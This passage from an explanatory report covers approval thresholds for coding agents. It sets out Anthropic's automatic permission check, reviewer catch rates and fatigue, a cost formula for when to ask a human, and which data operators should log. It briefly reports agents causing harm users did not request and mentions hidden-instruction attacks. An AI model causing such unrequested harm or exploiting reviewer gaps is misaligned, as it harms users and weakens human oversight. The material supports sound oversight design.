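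The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves and may have done different work in each, and a model graded the severity without an independent record of the damage.

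In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through hidden instructions. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured harm in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and 19.7% without any approval. These results don't verify Anthropic's rates because the reviewer was a different company's model.

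The testers' results also matter for the threshold, which assumed that a person always stops a harmful command. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability in a similar rule for agents that can pass a task to a stronger one. For harm, suppose the reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful commands. Asking then costs c + p(1 − r)L, and it is worthwhile only if

p > c / (rL)

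With the same costs as before, the threshold is 2% if the reviewer catches everything. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which raises the threshold to about 12%, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which raises it to 40%. By contrast, the simulated reviewers in CASEL caught 96%.

A low threshold can be counterproductive because it produces more questions, and tired reviewers catch less. People may also review questions more carefully when they are rare or more substantial. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

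### What to log

To revise the threshold, an operator needs to know how often harm follows at each level of estimated risk, how severe that harm is, how much time the agent's questions take, and how many harmful actions reviewers catch. The log should cover every proposed action, whether or not it ran.

- The threshold in force, along with the raw estimate and version details that recalibration already requires.
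- The run, the step number, and any earlier failures in the run, so that the operator can see whether risk builds up.
- What the software did, whether it asked a person, how long the answer took, and how many questions that person had already answered in the session. These show what a question costs and when reviewers tire.
- Whether harm followed (for blocked actions, from a tested sample), how many hours or how much money it cost, and whether anyone could undo it.
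- The reviewers' answers to occasional test prompts that show a dangerous command but can't run it, as in the August study. Ordinary approvals can't reveal how many harmful commands reviewers would miss.

Labels are most useful near the threshold. Suppose the software runs 500 actions with estimates averaging 1.8%, just below the 2% limit, and 20 turn out harmful instead of the expected nine. The agent's estimates in this range are almost certainly too low. Since 4% of these actions caused harm, the software should have asked before running them. The operator needs to correct the estimates or lower the threshold until the correction is ready.

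The costs need updating as well. If, according to the log, a question costs 2 instead of 1 and reviewers catch 80% of harmful commands, the threshold for a loss of 50 becomes 2/(0.8 × 50), or 5%. If the average loss in a later month is 200, the threshold falls to 1.25%.
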